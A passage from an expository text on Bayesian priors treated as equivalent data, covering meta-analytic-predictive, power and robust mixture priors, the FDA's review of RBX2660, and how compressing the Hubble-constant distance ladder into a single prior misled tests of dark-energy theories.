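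A more basic objection is that the same prior can be equivalent to different numbers of observations for different questions. The 20 earlier patients all received the treatment, so they count as 20 patients for the recovery rate with treatment and none for the rate without it. Suppose the new team wants to estimate the difference between the two rates and starts with uniform priors for both. The earlier patients then reduce the variance of the difference about as much as 3 new patients split evenly between treatment and no treatment.

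The same problem arises with priors that cover many parameters at once. In *What is your Prior Worth?*, Arena, Waldorp and Marsman (2026) study networks of variables, such as psychological symptoms, where a single prior covers every connection. They calculate a value for each parameter and an overall value, which is a kind of average. The values for individual parameters depend partly on the order in which the analyst lists the parameters.

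Even with one parameter, the number of observations a prior is worth depends on how variable the observations are. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* turned expert opinion about upadacitinib, a drug for Crohn's disease, into a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.70. The paper equates this prior with data from 5 patients if σ, the standard deviation of the observations, is 3.5 (the formula gives 4.2), and with data from 22 if σ is 8. The expert opinion is the same in both cases, but each patient provides less information when σ is larger, so more patients are needed to match it.

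Jones and colleagues distinguish the information in a prior from its effect on a particular analysis. Suppose the earlier study had recorded 2 recoveries in 20. The prior would still be worth 22 patients by the standard count, but it would pull the posterior mean down to 48%, although 67.5% of the new patients recovered. Another 22 patients like the new ones would almost never lower the mean that far. Jones and colleagues therefore measure a prior's effect after the data are in, as the number of further observations that would bring someone with a baseline prior closest to the same posterior. Such measures suit a finished analysis. But a team deciding how many patients to recruit needs a figure before it has any data, as Arena and colleagues note, so it has to use a measure that doesn't depend on the data.

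### Priors that no sample of patients could produce

The previous section tested whether the recovery rate is exactly 50%, using a prior that gave that value a probability of one half. No number of patients could turn the uniform prior into one like that, because the uniform prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, which data can't raise. After 5,000 recoveries in 10,000 patients, 95% of the posterior lies between 49% and 51%, yet the probability of exactly 50% is still zero. A lump of probability on one value has to be in the starting prior, and data can then raise or lower it.

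Heavy-tailed priors fail for another reason. A Student-t curve looks like a normal curve but leaves more probability far from the centre. Suppose single observations are normal with a standard deviation of 10, so that a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 carries as much information as 100 observations. If 100 new observations average 10, the posterior mean is 5, halfway between the two. If the prior is instead a Student-t with the same centre and scale and 3 degrees of freedom, which makes the tails very heavy, the posterior mean is about 9.6. The Student-t prior has almost no influence when the data are far from its centre, whereas 100 normal observations averaging 0 would keep their full weight whatever came later.

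The rules therefore disagree about how many observations the Student-t prior is worth. Neuenschwander and colleagues get 33 from its variance, 133 from the curvature at its centre and 67 from their own average. The disagreement can be worse for priors that mix two normal curves. In their example, each curve alone would be worth 25 observations, but the mixture is worth 0 under the method of Morita and colleagues, because the two curves merge into one flat-topped peak with no curvature at its centre. These differences matter in practice because trial teams use heavy-tailed priors. For example, Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, built one from 70 real patients and valued it at 26.

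A prior's tails can also be too light for any finite set of data to match. Regression models for recovery often put a normal prior on the log odds. Far from the centre, the logarithm of a normal curve falls with the square of the distance, while the log-likelihood of any finite set of patients falls only in proportion to the distance. Geyer objects that such a prior rules out extreme values more firmly than any finite amount of data could. For the same reason, Greenland and Christensen's invented records only approximate their normal prior, but the approximation is very close over the range that matters for diet and cancer, so the objection has little practical force there.

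### What is left of the difference between opinion and data

Once a prior has been rewritten as data, the distinction between the two makes no difference to calculating the posterior. The regression software in the breast cancer study processed the 348 invented records and the 362 real ones in the same way. Rewriting a prior as data can even improve an expert's opinion. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* recommends showing experts how many observations their opinion is equivalent to. This would help an expert who has treated six patients see that a prior equivalent to 200 observations is too strong.

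But people can check and reanalyse real records in ways they cannot with imaginary ones. An auditor can ask for the files of the 20 earlier patients and find that someone recorded two relapses as recoveries. If the new team starts to suspect that older patients recover less often, it can split the 20 by age and fit a different model. Imaginary patients have no ages unless the analyst invents those too. The real results could also have disappointed the people who collected them, whereas an expert who supplies 12 imaginary recoveries chooses that number. An analyst can check the expert's past forecasts, but that tests this prior only indirectly.

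So the equivalence holds within a model, while the argument for checkable records is about whether to trust the model's inputs. An analyst who uses invented records should therefore label them. A paper that described the breast cancer dataset as 710 records could report the correct posterior and still mislead readers, because nearly half of those records are invented.

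## What if the outside evidence concerns a similar but not identical quantity?

Adding the 20 earlier patients to the new 40 gave a recovery rate of 64.5%, on the assumption that both groups share one recovery rate. But the earlier patients might have attended a specialist hospital and had a milder form of the illness. Their 12 recoveries would still be evidence about the new patients, who took the same drug. Counting the earlier patients as 20 more of the same kind would overstate the precision of the estimate, while leaving them out would discard relevant evidence.

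The analyst can give each study its own parameter and state how far apart the parameters are likely to be. Building the outside evidence into the prior and treating it as further data still give the same posterior, as long as both use the same statement about that distance.

### A separate recovery rate for each study

The usual way to do this is the normal hierarchical model. Write θᵢ for the quantity that study i measures, yᵢ for the study's estimate of it and sᵢ for the standard error:

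$$y_i \mid \theta_i \sim N(\theta_i,\ s_i^2) \qquad\qquad \theta_i \mid \mu, \tau \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

The left-hand statement describes how a study's estimate varies by chance around that study's own θ. The right-hand statement describes heterogeneity, the real variation between studies in what they measure. The studies' θs scatter around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, every study measures the same quantity and the model reduces to plain pooling. As τ grows, each study provides less information about the others.

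The model treats the studies as exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would not change any of the analyst's probabilities. Exchangeable studies need not be identical. Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety Fecal Microbiota, Live (RBX2660)*, describe them as a representative sample from a larger population of possible studies. If the team knows that milder cases recover more often, the two studies are not exchangeable unless the model includes a term for severity.

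Normal distributions suit log odds better than percentages. The earlier study's recovery rate of 12 in 20 corresponds to log odds of 0.405, with a standard error of 0.456, and the new study's 27 in 40 corresponds to 0.731, with a standard error of 0.338. We set τ to 0.3 for now. With this τ, if one study's true recovery rate were 60%, there would be a 95% probability that the other's was between about 40% and 78%.

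### The two routes in the hierarchical model

On the prior route, the analyst uses the old study to predict the new study's θ. Start with a flat prior for μ. The old estimate misses μ for two reasons, chance and the old study's own departure from the mean, so after seeing it the analyst's uncertainty about μ has variance s₁² + τ². The new study's θ departs from μ as well, which adds another τ²:

$$\theta_2 \mid y_1, \tau \sim N(y_1,\ s_1^2 + 2\tau^2)$$

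Statisticians call this the meta-analytic-predictive prior, or MAP prior. In the example its mean is 0.405 and its variance is 0.208 + 0.18 = 0.388. When we update it on the new study, each source is weighted by one over its variance, so the new study gets 77% of the weight and the prior gets 23%. The posterior mean is 0.657, which corresponds to a recovery rate of 65.9%.

On the data route, the analyst fits both studies at once in a meta-analytic-combined (MAC) analysis. The analyst first estimates the common mean, μ. The variances around μ are 0.298 for the old study and 0.204 for the new one, so the weighted average of the two estimates is 0.599. The analyst then estimates the new study's θ by giving 44% of the weight to that study's own result, 0.731, and 56% to the estimated mean, 0.599. This also gives 0.657.

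The agreement doesn't depend on these numbers or on the normal curves. The joint probability of everything in the model is a long product, and the new data enter it only through the factor p(y_new | θ_new), because once the new study's θ is known, neither μ, τ nor the old studies say anything more about its results. To get the posterior for θ_new, the analyst averages over all the other unknowns. The new study's factor contains none of them, so it can stand outside the integral:

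$$p(\theta_{new} \mid y_{old}, y_{new}) \propto p(y_{new} \mid \theta_{new}) \int\!\!\int p(\theta_{new} \mid \mu, \tau)\; p(\mu, \tau \mid y_{old})\; d\mu\, d\tau$$

The integral is the MAP prior, and the MAC analysis computes the whole right-hand side. In *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a worked example from the drug company Novartis, Holzhauer and Weber credit the result to a 2014 paper by Schmidli and colleagues.

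Here is the new study's recovery rate under three values of τ, with normal approximations throughout:

| Heterogeneity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 (plain pooling) | 64.9% | 52% to 76% |
| τ = 0.3 | 65.9% | 52% to 78% |
| τ very large (old study ignored) | 67.5% | 52% to 80% |

### What one outside study can be worth

The MAP prior's variance cannot fall below 2τ², however many patients the old study had. At a recovery rate near 60%, an estimate from one patient has a variance of about 4.2 on the log-odds scale. With τ at 0.3, the 20 earlier patients provide as much information as about 11 new ones. With the same recovery rate, 2,000 earlier patients would provide as much as about 23 new ones, and adding even more would make almost no difference.

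More outside studies help in a way that more patients in one study cannot, because they pin down μ. For several old studies and a known τ, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, give the prior's variance as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_h w_h} + \tau^2, \qquad w_h = \frac{1}{s_h^2 + \tau^2}$$

As studies accumulate, the first term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches τ², the uncertainty about the next hospital that would remain even if the average across hospitals were known exactly. In the example, outside evidence with that variance would carry about as much information as data from 46 patients.

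Röver and Friede built a MAP prior for a planned heart-failure trial of the drug spironolactone from a finished trial with 3,445 patients. The finished trial had estimated the drug's effect very precisely, but under their assumptions about heterogeneity, the prior carried only as much information as 399 patients would. By the variance formula, chance error in the finished trial accounts for less than 5% of the prior's variance, so recruiting ten times as many patients would barely have changed the prior.

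### Two studies cannot reveal their own heterogeneity

So far τ has been a number picked for illustration. In practice nobody knows it, and a single old study says nothing about it, because one estimate has no spread. The analyst has to give τ a prior of its own, and the MAP prior then averages over the possible values. Its variance becomes

$$s_1^2 + 2\,E[\tau^2]$$

where E[τ²] is the average of τ² under that prior.

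Röver and Friede illustrate this with a trial that tested whether the drug ramipril slows Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease, in children. Only 20 patients entered the randomised comparison. The trial's designers had planned from the start to add observational data, which covered 70 patients. Both sources estimated a hazard ratio, the rate at which the disease progresses with the drug divided by the rate without it, so values below 1 favour the drug.

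| Source | Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational data | 70 | 0.53 | 0.22 to 1.29 |
| Randomised trial | 20 | 0.51 | 0.12 to 2.20 |
| Trial, with the hierarchical model | | 0.52 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

For τ, the analysis used a half-normal prior (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero) with scale 0.5, so E[τ²] is 0.25. The observational estimate has a standard error of 0.451 on the logarithmic scale, so the variance of the MAP prior is 0.451² + 2 × 0.25 = 0.70. Most of that variance comes from doubt about whether the two groups are comparable, which is why the 70 outside patients count for only about 26.

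They still narrowed the trial's interval to 67% of its original width on the logarithmic scale, which would otherwise have taken about 24 more randomised patients. Plain pooling would have narrowed it further, to roughly 0.25 to 1.12 by a normal calculation. All of these intervals include a hazard ratio of 1, so borrowing made the estimate more precise but did not settle whether ramipril works.

The variance alone doesn't fully describe the MAP prior, because averaging normal curves of different widths gives a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal curve of the same variance has. With that normal curve as the prior, the final interval would run from about 0.17 to 1.54 instead of 0.19 to 1.39. The MAP prior's sharper peak narrows the interval when studies agree closely, as these two did.

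How much the 70 patients count depends heavily on the prior for τ. When Röver and Friede halved its scale to 0.25, the patients' value rose to 46 patients, and when they doubled the scale to 1, it fell to 13. The shape of the prior mattered much less. Across seven shapes with the same median, the value stayed between 23 and 27, although the most heavy-tailed shapes gave far more probability to extreme differences. The half-normal scale is therefore the choice that readers should examine, and they have to judge it on outside grounds, because neither study shows what it should be.

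An analyst who finds it odd to imagine a population of studies from just one can instead treat the old study as a biased measurement of the new study's θ. With a flat prior on μ, this gives the same estimate as the hierarchical model if the typical bias is √2 × τ. A kidney specialist can try to judge how far the old result might be from what the new study would find.

### What happens when the studies disagree

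Once τ has a prior, the amount of borrowing depends on the results, which statisticians call dynamic borrowing. On the data route, a wide gap between the two estimates is evidence that τ is large, so the old study gets less weight. On the prior route, the analyst doesn't need to revisit τ, because the MAP prior has heavy tails and so has less influence when the new data are far from its centre. Both routes give the same posterior.

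Röver and Friede (2020), in *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, consider a new study of 25 patients that borrows information from an old one of 400. Plain pooling would give the new study 6% of the weight in its own estimate. With a half-normal prior of scale 0.5 for τ, its weight is 29% when the two estimates coincide and 63% when they are so far apart that their intervals no longer overlap. The weight is lowest when the estimates agree, so researchers can calculate the minimum before collecting any data. Röver and Friede conclude that fears of a large old study swamping a small new one are mostly unwarranted. That is fair for the prior they used, but a prior concentrated near τ = 0 would lower the minimum towards 6%.

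Analysts who build the outside evidence into the prior call its disagreement with the new data "prior-data conflict", which suggests a fault in the prior. If they treat the outside evidence as further data instead, the same disagreement looks like ordinary heterogeneity between two studies. Holzhauer and Weber prefer to think of conflict as a matter of degree, because a small trial can produce surprising results by chance and an analyst can rarely be sure that a conflict is real.

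### Several new studies at once

A MAP prior for one θ is not enough if the outside evidence has to inform several new studies. Suppose two new teams use the treatment. Given the old study and a τ of 0.3, each team's θ has a prior variance of 0.388, as before. But both θs depend on the same uncertain μ, whose variance is 0.298, so their correlation is 0.77. If each team used the MAP prior separately, the analysis would ignore this correlation. It would lose the information each new study provides about the other team's θ, and it would make the average of the two θs look more precise than it is.

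The solution is to use the joint posterior for μ and τ from the old studies as the prior when analyzing new ones. The old studies provide information about any number of new ones only through those two quantities. The prior has to be joint because the plausible values of μ can depend on τ.

Holzhauer and Weber's example of this concerns heart attacks and similar events in 54 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, with the control groups of 64 other trials as outside evidence. To build that evidence into the prior, the analyst has to approximate a two-dimensional distribution for the mean and the spread of the log event rates, which they describe as a non-standard extension of the method. To treat it as further data, the analyst enters all 118 trials and fits the model. The posterior is the same in principle, but treating the evidence as data is much less trouble.

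Software usually produces the MAP prior as a large random sample, and the analyst fits a formula to it. Even for a single new study, the two routes therefore agree only as well as the formula fits. The fit is worst in the tails, where the sample has few points, and the tails determine how quickly the old evidence loses influence when it conflicts with the new data.

### Counting each outside patient as a fraction

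A simpler way to discount outside evidence is the power prior. The analyst raises the old study's likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the starting prior:

$$p(\theta \mid e, a_0) \propto p(\theta)\; p(e \mid \theta)^{a_0}$$

A power a₀ of 1 pools the two studies fully, and a power of 0 excludes the old one. With a₀ at one half, the 12 recoveries and 8 failures count as 6 and 4. The even starting prior becomes Beta(7,5), and the new study turns it into Beta(34,18), with a mean of 65.4%. Treating the old study as further data gives the same posterior if the analyst counts each earlier patient as half a patient. The same kind of weighting reproduces a power prior with any fixed a₀.

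For a fixed τ, one old study and normal curves, the power prior is the MAP prior in another notation. Raising a normal likelihood to the power a₀ divides its precision, so the variance s₁² becomes s₁²/a₀. Setting that equal to s₁² + 2τ² gives

$$a_0 = \left(\frac{2\tau^2}{s_1^2} + 1\right)^{-1}$$

For the earlier study with τ at 0.3, a₀ is 0.54, which is where the figure of 11 patients out of 20 comes from.

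The formula also shows that choosing a₀ directly is awkward, because the right value depends on s₁ and therefore on the size of the old study. A team that decides to count each earlier patient as half would count 2,000 patients as 1,000, when a τ of 0.3 makes them equivalent to 23. Wang and colleagues give this as a weakness of fixed powers, because a large enough old study can then dominate the posterior even when the new data contradict it. τ is also easier to form an opinion about than an exponent, because it is in the units of the result.

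Many analysts want the data to determine a₀, so they give it a prior too. The original method only multiplied the discounted likelihood by a prior for a₀. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains that this is flawed because constants in the likelihood affect which values of a₀ look plausible. These constants normally cancel, but here they are also raised to the power a₀.

In the recovery example, suppose a₀ is equally likely to be 1 (full borrowing) or 0 (no borrowing). The likelihood of 12 recoveries in 20 includes a factor of 125,970, the number of ways to choose which 12 recover. With this factor, the original method gives full borrowing a probability of 11% after the new study. If an analyst had recorded the recoveries in order, the likelihood would not include the factor, and the probability would be about one in a million. Yet the order gives no information about the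 recovery rate. The original method therefore violates the likelihood principle, under which likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor should lead to the same conclusions.

Both answers are also far too low. Any number to the power zero is 1, so the option of ignoring the old study is scored as if it had given the 12 recoveries a probability of 1. Rescaling the discounted prior so that it integrates to 1 at every value of a₀ fixes both problems. With this normalised power prior, the constant cancels and full borrowing has a probability of 73%, whichever way the analyst recorded the data.

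With normal data and a flat starting prior, the normalised power prior is straightforward to match by treating the old study as data that measured θ with an unknown extra error, which inflated its variance to s₁²/a₀. In general the match is less natural, because the rescaling factor depends on the starting prior and so can't be part of any likelihood for the old data. An analyst can still do the whole calculation in one step.

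Even with normalising, a pair of studies provides little information about a₀. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) considers two studies with nearly identical estimates, 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06. With a uniform prior on a₀, the mean of a₀ rises only from 0.50 to about 0.58. Under that prior, the mean could not exceed 0.6, however large the studies were and however well they agreed, so even matching results would not give the old study its full weight.

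### Priors that prepare for conflict

A robust mixture prior allows for the possibility that the outside evidence is irrelevant. The analyst gives some weight to an informative prior built from the old study and the rest to a vague prior. Updating on the new data revises both priors and shifts weight toward the one that predicted the data better.

For simplicity, let the informative part be Beta(13,9) and the vague part the uniform prior, with half the weight on each. As in the Bayes factor example, the probability of 27 recoveries in 40 is 0.065 under the informative part and 0.024 under the vague part, so the informative part's weight rises from 50% to 73%. If only 8 of the 40 had recovered, that weight would have dropped to 3%, and the estimate would have been about 22%, close to the 21% from the new study alone and far from the 34% from pooling.

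The normalised power prior also gave 73%, because a mixture of "use it all" and "ignore it" is a power prior with a₀ equal to 1 or 0. The mixture also has an exact counterpart on the data route. The analyst fits both studies together in a model where they share a recovery rate with probability w and otherwise have unrelated rates. The old study alone provides no evidence about whether the rate is shared, so the weight on sharing stays at w until the new results arrive, as it does on the prior route.

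The weight is harder to interpret when the informative part is a MAP prior, because a MAP prior already allows for some difference between the studies. Holzhauer and Weber say that such weights have no simple interpretation.

A more serious problem arises when the vague part is very wide, because it then spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts every result badly. Suppose the two parts start with equal weight, the informative part predicts a new estimate of 0, give or take 1, and the estimate turns out to be 4. If the vague part predicts 0, give or take 10, the informative part's weight falls from 50% to under 1%. If the vague part predicts 0, give or take 10,000, the informative part's weight rises to 77% despite the conflict. This is a form of Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) proves that the problem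 comes from fixing the weight without regard to the width, and that choosing the two together avoids it. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) finds that a prior adapts to conflict faster when its vague part carries about as much information as one observation than when that part is much wider.

Holzhauer and Weber favour a robust version of the combined analysis. They add a single term, β, for a systematic difference between the old and new studies, and give it a double-exponential prior with scale 0.5, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. On the log scale of event rates, this prior gives a 50% chance that the old and new rates differ by a factor of less than 1.4, and a 5% chance that they differ by a factor of more than 4.5. The old studies count nearly in full if β is close to zero, and for almost nothing if it is large.

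For one new trial, this method can also be expressed exactly as a prior. The term shifts the new trial's θ by a random amount, so the analyst can convolve the ordinary MAP prior with the double-exponential distribution. For several new trials, the same shift applies to all of them, and they again need a joint prior.

The robust mixture and the robust combined analysis behave differently under moderate conflict. The mixture keeps most of the old evidence's weight up to a point and then drops it abruptly, while the combined analysis reduces the weight gradually. Holzhauer's simulations favoured the gradual version for event rates, though Holzhauer and Weber add that there is no experience yet with continuous outcomes such as test scores. In the rosiglitazone data the choice hardly mattered, because the new trials had 18,000 patients and the outside evidence could add little. The outside control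 groups had fewer events, about 0.009 per patient-year against 0.013 in the new trials' control groups, so the ordinary combined analysis made the drug look slightly worse than the robust one did.

### A trial that needed its predecessor

Borrowing mattered much more for RBX2660, the gut-bacteria product later sold as REBYOTA. Its makers had planned two large final trials of about 300 patients each. Recruitment was difficult because patients could get similar treatment without risking a placebo, and the FDA agreed to a single phase 3 trial, PUNCH CD3, that would borrow data from an earlier phase 2 trial. Treatment counted as successful if the infection did not return within eight weeks.

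Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3*, report these counts for the main analysis:

| Trial | RBX2660 | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 8.8 points |
| Phase 2 | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 19.9 points |

*RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection*, the supplement to the paper by Khanna, Assi and colleagues, describes a joint hierarchical analysis of both trials. This analysis treats the phase 2 evidence as further data, but the FDA was also right, in its guidance, to call that evidence an informative prior, because the two approaches are equivalent.

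The model gave a probability of 0.991 that RBX2660 beats placebo, compared with 0.986 in the company's original analysis. The two trials had defined their analysis groups differently, and the FDA asked the company to apply the phase 3 definitions to both to make the trials more nearly exchangeable. This changed the result by removing four patients from the borrowed phase 2 data, three on RBX2660 and one on placebo, all of whom had counted as failures. The FDA also checked the definition of success and the length of follow-up, but aligning those changed no counts.

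The probability had to exceed 0.975 to count as one successful trial, and about 0.9993 to stand in for two. The result passed the lower threshold and missed the higher one. To see how much the phase 2 data contributed, we can set the model's results beside some rough normal calculations, which treat each difference in success rates as a normal measurement with a flat prior:

| Analysis | Difference | Probability that RBX2660 is better |
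|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 alone (rough calculation) | 8.8 points | 0.92 |
| Average of the two trials' differences, weighted by precision (rough calculation) | 11.6 points | 0.984 |
| Hierarchical model, original phase 2 groups | 12.3 points | 0.986 |
| Hierarchical model, aligned groups | 13.1 points | 0.991 |
| All patients merged into one trial (rough calculation) | 13.7 points | 0.994 |

Without borrowing, the trial would probably have missed even the lower threshold.

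The hierarchical model's figure in the table, 0.991, is higher than the 0.984 from pooling the two differences, even though a hierarchical model is supposed to borrow less than full pooling. This happens because of the placebo groups. Merging all the patients produces an even higher figure, partly because of bias. Phase 2 supplied 34% of the merged placebo patients but only 18% of the merged RBX2660 patients, and phase 2 patients did worse on placebo. Merging would therefore make RBX2660 look about 3 points better than placebo even if it did nothing.

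The hierarchical model keeps the trials separate, so it avoids that mistake. But it borrows information between trials about the placebo success rate as well as the treatment effect. For phase 3, it estimates a success rate of 70.6% for RBX2660 patients, almost the same as the observed 71.2%, and 57.5% for placebo patients, well below the observed 62.4%. Its estimated treatment effect is therefore larger than the observed one almost entirely because its placebo estimate is lower. The phase 2 result pulled that estimate down, and a prior centred near 50% probably contributed.

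There is good reason to doubt that the two placebo rates are exchangeable. Phase 2 required at least two recurrences before entry, while phase 3 required only one, and about a third of the phase 3 patients had had just one. Khanna and colleagues note that the risk of another recurrence rises with each infection, and suggest this may be why phase 3 placebo patients did better than expected. If so, the higher phase 3 placebo rate reflected a real difference between the patients, and the model should not have pulled it down so far. For much the same reason, Wang and colleagues advise that borrowing the difference between treatment and control may be safer than borrowing success rates.

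Borrowing only the difference would still assume that the treatment helps both kinds of patient about equally, and the phase 3 data can't confirm that. In the FDA's briefing document, RBX2660 beat placebo by 16.1 points among patients with more than three earlier episodes and by 5.4 points among the rest. Moving patients with exactly three episodes into the first group reverses the pattern, to 4.3 points in that group and 18.6 in the other. The groups are too small to show whether the treatment's effect depends on severity.

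The FDA's outside advisers voted 13 to 4 that the data supported the product's effectiveness, though some worried about how robust the Bayesian result was. The rough calculations suggest that their concern was justified, because the probability was about 0.92 with the phase 3 patients alone, and the increase to 0.991 depended on how similar the two trials were.

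## How can outside evidence be lost or counted twice on its way into a prior?

The doubts about RBX2660 concerned how similar two trials were, but analysts can also mishandle evidence that everyone agrees is relevant. An analyst who condenses an earlier study into a prior may leave out part of what the study found, or may count the same results twice in the analysis. Either mistake breaks one of the conditions under which the two routes agree. Both can also happen when the evidence is treated as further data, but they are harder to notice in a prior because the finished curve doesn't show what went into it.

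### What a one-parameter prior leaves out

Suppose the doctors in the earlier study were too strict, by an unknown amount, in deciding who had recovered. The stricter they were, the higher the true recovery rate must have been to produce the same records. The earlier study therefore leaves two linked unknowns, the recovery rate θ and the doctors' strictness ν. Strictness is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the data but is not of interest in itself. Choose units in which the best estimate of each unknown is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.9.

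Now the new study employs the same doctors and checks their judgements against a laboratory test, which reveals their strictness almost exactly. Leave aside what the new patients show about θ directly. Given ν, the earlier evidence puts θ at 0.9ν, with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.44$$

An analyst who had kept only a prior for θ, "0, give or take 1", would learn nothing about θ from the laboratory test, so the standard deviation would stay at 1. The centre could also be badly off. If the strictness turns out to be 2, the full evidence gives an estimate of 1.8, give or take 0.44, while the one-parameter prior is still centred on 0.

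The general formula shows when the shortcut is safe:

$$p(\theta \mid e, x) \propto \int p(x \mid \theta, \nu)\; p(\theta, \nu \mid e)\; d\nu$$

If the probability of the new data does not depend on ν, that probability comes out of the integral over ν, and a prior for θ alone is enough. Otherwise the prior has to cover both θ and ν. Zero correlation between the two does not justify using a prior for θ alone, because the new data might depend on their sum, and then what the outside evidence showed about ν also matters. Entering the summary "0, give or take 1" as a data point instead does not help, because the summary also leaves out the link between θ and ν.

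### How astronomers measure the expansion of the universe

The best-documented case of this mistake concerns the Hubble constant, H₀, which is the present expansion rate of the universe. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes from us. An H₀ of 70 means that each extra megaparsec of distance (about 3.3 million light years) adds 70 kilometres per second to that speed.

Two ways of finding H₀ disagree, a discrepancy cosmologists call the Hubble tension. One uses the standard model of cosmology to calculate today's expansion rate from the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light that telescopes can detect, and gives about 67. The other, the distance ladder, gives about 73.

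In the first step of the ladder, astronomers find the distances of nearby stars and galaxies by geometry, for example from the shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. They use those distances to calibrate Cepheids, stars whose true brightness can be calculated from how quickly they pulsate. Cepheids then give the distances of galaxies where someone has seen a Type Ia supernova, the explosion of a white dwarf star. After some corrections, these supernovae all have nearly the same true peak brightness. Once the Cepheid distances have established that brightness, astronomers can calculate how far away other supernovae are from how faint they look. Finally, they compare the distances of many such supernovae with their redshifts. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, so it shows how much the universe has grown since the light set out.

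Astronomers express the true peak brightness as an absolute magnitude, M_B, where lower numbers mean brighter objects. For Type Ia supernovae, M_B is about −19.2.

SH0ES, the team behind the best-known distance ladder, uses distant supernovae at redshifts between 0.023 and 0.15, roughly 300 million to 2 billion light years away. Its 2021 result for the present expansion rate was 73.2 ± 1.3. The team inferred this rate from light that left the supernovae hundreds of millions of years ago, by assuming that the expansion has changed smoothly since.

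So the nearby steps of the ladder inform M_B, and getting H₀ also requires the distant supernovae. Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024) show how tightly the two quantities are linked in *Effects of type Ia supernovae absolute magnitude priors on the Hubble constant*. With a prior of −19.253 ± 0.027 on M_B, they obtained an H₀ of 72.84 ± 0.81 from the supernovae, but the same data gave 70.56 ± 11.74 when M_B could lie anywhere between −21 and −17.

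### A theory that fitted the summary but not the supernovae

Many researchers testing new theories used the distance ladder's final number as a normal prior on H₀. Efstathiou (2021), in *To H0 or not to H0?*, called this "a huge and lossy compression" of the Cepheid and supernova data.

Camarena and Marra (2021), in *On the use of the local prior on the absolute magnitude*, showed the effect this compression can have by testing a theory about dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration. Dark energy's behaviour depends on a number, w. In the standard model w is −1, which keeps the density of dark energy constant. If w is below −1, the density grows as the universe expands. In the "hockey-stick" theory they tested, w stays at −1 for nearly all of history and then drops sharply. They compared this with a simpler theory in which w is constant but not necessarily −1.

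They fitted both theories to the microwave background, 1,048 supernovae and baryon acoustic oscillations, a characteristic spacing between galaxies used to measure distances. They added the distance ladder to these data, first as a prior on H₀ (73.2 ± 1.3) and then as a prior on M_B (−19.244 ± 0.037). The misfit in the table is χ², which falls by 2 when the logarithm of the likelihood rises by 1.

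| Prior from the ladder | Theory | Misfit | Best-fitting H₀ | Best-fitting M_B | Gap from the ladder's M_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On H₀ | Constant w | 1045.8 | 69.6 | −19.39 | 3.8 standard deviations |
| On H₀ | Hockey stick | 1035.1 | 72.5 | −19.42 | 4.9 standard deviations |
| On M_B | Constant w | 1051.9 | 69.4 | −19.39 | 3.8 standard deviations |
| On M_B | Hockey stick | 1055.4 | 69.3 | −19.41 | 4.4 standard deviations |

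With the prior on H₀, the hockey stick wins by 10.7, which means that at its best it makes the data about 210 times more probable than its rival does. It also seems to remove the Hubble tension. With the prior on M_B it loses by 3.5, a factor of about 6 the other way. (It can lose despite having an extra parameter because the fit allowed the plunge only at redshifts between 0.01 and 0.1.)

In the winning version, w dropped to about −14 at a redshift of 0.01, within roughly the last 140 million years. The light from the distant supernovae in the last step of the SH0ES ladder is all older than that. The late drop therefore raised today's expansion rate enough to satisfy the prior on H₀ but left the distances of those supernovae almost unchanged. Those distances required the supernovae to be considerably brighter than the Cepheid measurements indicated. The prior on H₀ no longer contained any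 information about brightness, so this conflict added nothing to the misfit.

Benevento, Hu and Raveri (2020), in *Can Late Dark Energy Transitions Raise the Hubble constant?*, had already found the same thing with a sudden late rise in dark energy. They got an expansion rate of 72.5 ± 1.85 when they used the ladder as a prior on H₀, and 69.17 ± 1.09 when they used it to calibrate the supernovae.

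The lost link can also produce a false detection. Greene and Cyr-Racine (2021), in *Hubble distancing*, estimated how large a late boost to the expansion rate the data support in a theory of this kind. The estimate was 9.1% ± 4.8% with a prior on H₀, but 2.2% ± 2.2% with a likelihood built from the ladder's distances, which is no evidence of a boost. They describe the first figure as a detection at more than 3.5 standard deviations, but 9.1 is only 1.9 times 4.8, so the spurious signal looks weaker than they suggest.

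A prior on H₀ can still be adequate for some purposes. Benevento and colleagues found that the two priors gave equivalent results in the standard model. *Type Ia supernovae data with scalar-tensor gravity* (2021) reports that they were consistent for theories of gravity that alter the recent expansion smoothly. Greene and Cyr-Racine also tried a theory that changes only the early universe, by varying the effective number of neutrino types. They estimated that number as 3.344 ± 0.149 with the prior on H₀ and 3.340 ± 0.148 with the full likelihood. A summary that loses nothing under one hypothesis can therefore lose the decisive part of the evidence under another, and whoever publishes it can't know which hypotheses people will later test with it.

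### The repaired summary

Camarena and Marra's remedy is to use a prior on M_B together with the distant supernovae. This prior is still a single number with an error, but the number is better chosen. The nearby steps of the ladder involve no assumptions about how the universe expands, and they bear on the expansion only through supernova brightness. M_B therefore contains almost all the information they provide about cosmology.

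The exception is any error that nearby and distant supernovae share. Efstathiou advises that M_B is a sufficient summary if the analyst ignores the correlations this creates, as SH0ES did at the time. Otherwise the summary has to be a list of distances and a covariance matrix, a table of how the errors in each pair of measurements vary together.

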